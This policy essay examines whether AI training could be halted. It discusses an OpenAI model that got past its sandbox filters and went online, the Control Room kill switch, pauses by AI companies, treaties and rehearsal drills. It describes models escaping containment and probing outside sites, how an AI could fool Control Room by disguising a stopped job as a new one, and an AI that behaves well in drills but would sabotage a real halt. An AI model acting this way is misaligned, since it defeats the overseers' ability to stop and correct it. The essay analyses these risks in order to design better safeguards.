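On 20 September an OpenAI research model that should have been offline found a gap in the filters around its training environment and sent questions to a chatbot on the internet. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the timings from the company's incident report. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first question got through, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

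OpenAI had set itself a stricter standard in August. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If the September alert was of that kind, they took five times as long as they should have. OpenAI did stop the run, so it was able to, but its speed also matters because an agent attacking other computers could do a lot of damage in two and a half hours.

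In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a new system of the same name for stopping research jobs, and said that it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains how it works in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A running job has to keep requesting output from the model, and when the monitoring system marks the job for stopping, its next request fails. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay of up to 35 seconds, which arises because one part of the system stores permissions for a short time. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, every request fails until it works again.

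That last feature is a good defence against finks but a weaker one against masks. An AI system that disabled Control Room to avoid a halt would stop its own output. To avoid the halt and keep producing output, it would have to leave Control Room running and deceive it, perhaps by disguising a job that staff had stopped as a new one.

The 35 seconds are measured from the decision to stop a job, but the two and a half hours in September are measured from the alert. The published timings don't show how long staff took to decide. If deciding took most of the two and a half hours, a faster switch would have saved little time. Monitoring models can now pause some jobs without waiting for a person, but that relies on an automatic stop, which is what failed in September.

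Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company has separate arrangements for its public models. Stan reports that experts doubt whether a switch is enough for the public models. Large models run in many data centres, which engineers design to keep going when one part fails, and a company may not control all of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also lists people's dependence on AI and the difficulty of detecting a problem among the reasons an off switch may not be enough, although in September detection worked well and the difficulty was in stopping.

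### Pausing a company's research

OpenAI then paused work on its most capable models until 1 October, and has since described its new safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the pause covered training, evaluation and any use of those models with tools. The company abandoned the model that had got online and planned to retrain it from scratch. It had already paused some training for two weeks in the summer, after its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), OpenAI says it expects to have to "hit pause" again.

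So a leading developer can stop its most valuable research when its managers decide to, and the decisions don't seem to have set off a revolt among staff or investors. But OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays", and that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. The pauses were also short, and eleven days is not long enough to show whether the cost would eventually wear a company down, as it did Estlund's Janna after she had kept her money out of South Africa for a long time.

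At first, Anthropic argued in August that it didn't need to pause because its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require it to, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In November, however, it delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the stage when a model learns from a huge body of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay is at least six weeks and that Amodei would extend it if necessary. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects.

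Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Both could be right, since Anthropic may have delayed its own model by six weeks but the arrival of dangerous AI by only about 5–7% of that time.

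An example with invented figures shows one way this could happen. Three developers are on course to build a dangerous model, and only the date when the first of them finishes matters to everyone else.

| Invented figures | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | First dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody delays | Day 300 | Day 303 | Day 340 | Day 300 |
| Only A delays by 42 days | Day 342 | Day 303 | Day 340 | Day 303 |
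| Only C delays by 42 days | Day 300 | Day 303 | Day 382 | Day 300 |
| All three delay by 42 days | Day 342 | Day 345 | Day 382 | Day 342 |

If the leader delays alone, the first dangerous model arrives later by the length of the delay or by the leader's head start, whichever is shorter. A delay by anyone else achieves nothing. (The forecasters' estimate needn't depend on such a small head start. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, which could make up some of the lost time.)

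In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports the complaint that they wanted Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The complaint is fair about each company's own work, but the table shows why a company that could easily stop that work might still need help to delay the first dangerous model.

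Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a pause changed anything. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's announcement on the forum LessWrong, as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case the delay would be a mimic, since pretraining would have stopped regardless for commercial reasons. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would expose such a trick. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". The possibility of a mimic is a good reason to want that verification.

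### A regulator's order

On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody had been hurt. After the ban, it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Fortune reported that, as of 18 November, Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

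California had the specific ability to redirect these cars. When it banned them from freeways, Waymo took them off and went further than the state had asked. Waymo says in its defence that its cars are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, which may be a reason to think the ban unwise but didn't prevent it from taking effect.

It would be harder to do the same with AI training, which takes place in private buildings in many countries. Waymo's cars drive on public roads where the police can see them, and one company controls them all. California also achieves its aim if the cars drive somewhere else, since it only wants them off its own freeways, but a dangerous training run would still be dangerous if it moved from California to another country.

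American politicians have proposed giving governments a comparable power over advanced AI. Stan describes a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous system to slow down or shut down. Senator John Kennedy's bill would leave control of the shutdown switch with the companies, and Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. California's governor has told officials to advance a shutdown system for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works.

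The United States has the general ability to regulate dangerous technology, as it does with aircraft and medicines. Its specific ability to halt an AI training run is less certain until it passes similar laws for AI and somebody builds a way to shut down a training run. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre.

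### Models that nobody can recall

Waymo issued two safety recalls in November, but a developer can't recall an open-weight model. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who downloads them can run, copy and modify the model on their own hardware. Control Room can't stop a copy running on someone else's computer. Amodei's proposal in June would let the government block or reverse the release of a dangerous model, but reversing it works only if the company kept the weights to itself.

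Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Raschka used benchmark scores, which may not reflect the most dangerous abilities. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

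Suppose governments decide today on a worldwide halt and need a year to put it into effect, while development continues at its present pace. If open-weight models stay three months behind, then on the day training stops, anyone will be able to download a model as good as the best public closed model of nine months from now, and the halt couldn't undo that progress.

Open-weight models therefore don't make a halt to training impossible, since training a much better model would still take a great many chips, but they do limit what a halt can achieve. They also set a deadline for keeping a dangerous capability out of general circulation. Once a closed model has the capability, governments have roughly three months to prevent the release of an open model that also has it, or six to seven months if the danger is in cybersecurity. A legislature that needs several years to pass a law would miss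 either deadline, so it would have to pass the law before anyone knew which capability it was for.

### Deciding together

If a delay by one company achieves little, the companies could delay together. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents, and promised outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

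The Paris Call provides almost no evidence about whether a decision to change course would be carried out. Its signatories can keep their promises without stopping anything, and a promise to act where appropriate doesn't show that they are able to act. It is still good that rivals will warn one another of serious incidents.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, goes further by proposing shared safety standards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before they crossed each of a series of agreed thresholds. Common rules would reduce the competitive disadvantage of pausing, which OpenAI says it has already experienced. The proposal doesn't yet specify the first threshold or how a developer would pass the check. The Information's *OpenAI’s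 ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get every leading developer to agree.

The decision to cooperate may also create an obstacle to carrying it out. On 12 September, Oreskovic (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* that Altman thought that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside, and that a coordinated plan might be coming soon. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown.

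If leaders' statements in favour of slowing down are enough to prompt a lawsuit, a pact to slow down could prompt more. If a court forbade the companies to coordinate, the lawsuit would be a fink, because the first move towards a joint slowdown would have led to the loss of their legal power to complete it. If the lawsuit only led their lawyers to advise them to keep quiet, it would be a mask, because they would still have that power. The lawsuit hasn't clearly been either so far. Since September, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Paris Call and OpenAI has published its proposal. Anthropic's delay was its own decision, so it doesn't show whether the companies could have delayed together.

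Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law to allow talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the idea. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might remove much of the obstacle with few drawbacks. The antitrust problem would also largely disappear if governments ordered a halt, since the companies would then be obeying the law rather than making a deal with one another.

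### What a worldwide halt would need

Anthropic has suggested a way for the world to slow or pause AI development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company gave few specifics, but loosely modelled its proposal on arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. All the leading developers would have to take part, and they would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down, and thought Amodei wanted to go "full speed ahead".

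*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes what governments could build in advance to be able to halt AI development if they later decided to. Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis wrote it as part of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence. The team also drafted a treaty that year, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited how much computing power anyone could use to train a model. Members would track AI chips, check how they were used, and ban research that brought superintelligence closer.

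The team believed this would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it immediately, but warned that better AI or better training methods could make it less effective. As an invented example, if a dangerous model takes ten times as much computing power as the treaty allows, and improved methods halve that requirement every year, the model will fit under the limit after about three years and four months. Governments could lower the limit as methods improved, but this would restrict more and more ordinary computing.

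In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describe six largely independent ways for countries to check that others are keeping such an agreement. Some use security features in the chips or separate devices attached to them, while others rely on people, such as whistleblowers. If one method failed, others might still catch a country that cheated. But many of the devices had not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

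These studies suggest that humanity has something close to a general ability to halt training. Experts know roughly what to build, and engineers seem able to build everything they propose. The specific ability is mostly missing, because much of the equipment a government would need to halt training this week doesn't exist. The claim that training would stop if governments chose to halt it may well be true if they have a few years to carry out the choice, but false if they have a few weeks.

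Governments would have worse options if they waited until AI was already out of control. Another RAND study, Michael Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), considered using specialised AI to hunt down a rogue system, shutting down the internet, and destroying electronics with the pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. Vermeer doubted that any would work, and the last two would do enormous harm either way.

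### Rehearsing a halt

Governments and companies could find out more by rehearsing a halt. The leading developers could agree to stop all large training runs for two days while inspectors checked their data centres. The organisers would secretly tell a few teams to keep training and hide it. The rehearsal would show how long each site took to stop and how many of the hidden runs the inspectors found.

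Drills would probably also reveal some ordinary mistakes. Before 20 September, OpenAI expected its training runs to stop automatically, and it learned otherwise only when one of them didn't. A drill might have shown the same thing without a model on the internet. The developers could start with a drill inside each company, then have pairs of companies inspect each other. The inspections would test whether each company would trust what it saw of its rival's halt, which no company can test alone.

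A run of successful drills would be weaker evidence than it sounds. If a halt would fail 26% of the time, ten drills in a row would still all succeed about one time in twenty, even if they were as difficult as a real halt. They would be easier, because a company would lose little from two days without training compared with two years, so few would be tempted to cheat. An AI system that would sabotage a real halt might also recognise a drill and not interfere, which would make people overconfident. The organisers could reduce this risk by not announcing the date and by giving the order through the same channels as a real one. They would also have to keep the list of hidden runs off any computer that the AI systems could read.

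Drills could also teach potential cheats where the inspectors look. To limit this, the organisers could publish how many hidden runs the inspectors found but not how they found them. Some companies would presumably refuse to take part, and it would be useful to know why. A company that objected to losing two days of training might still stop in an emergency, but one that objected to letting inspectors in would object to a real halt for the same reason.
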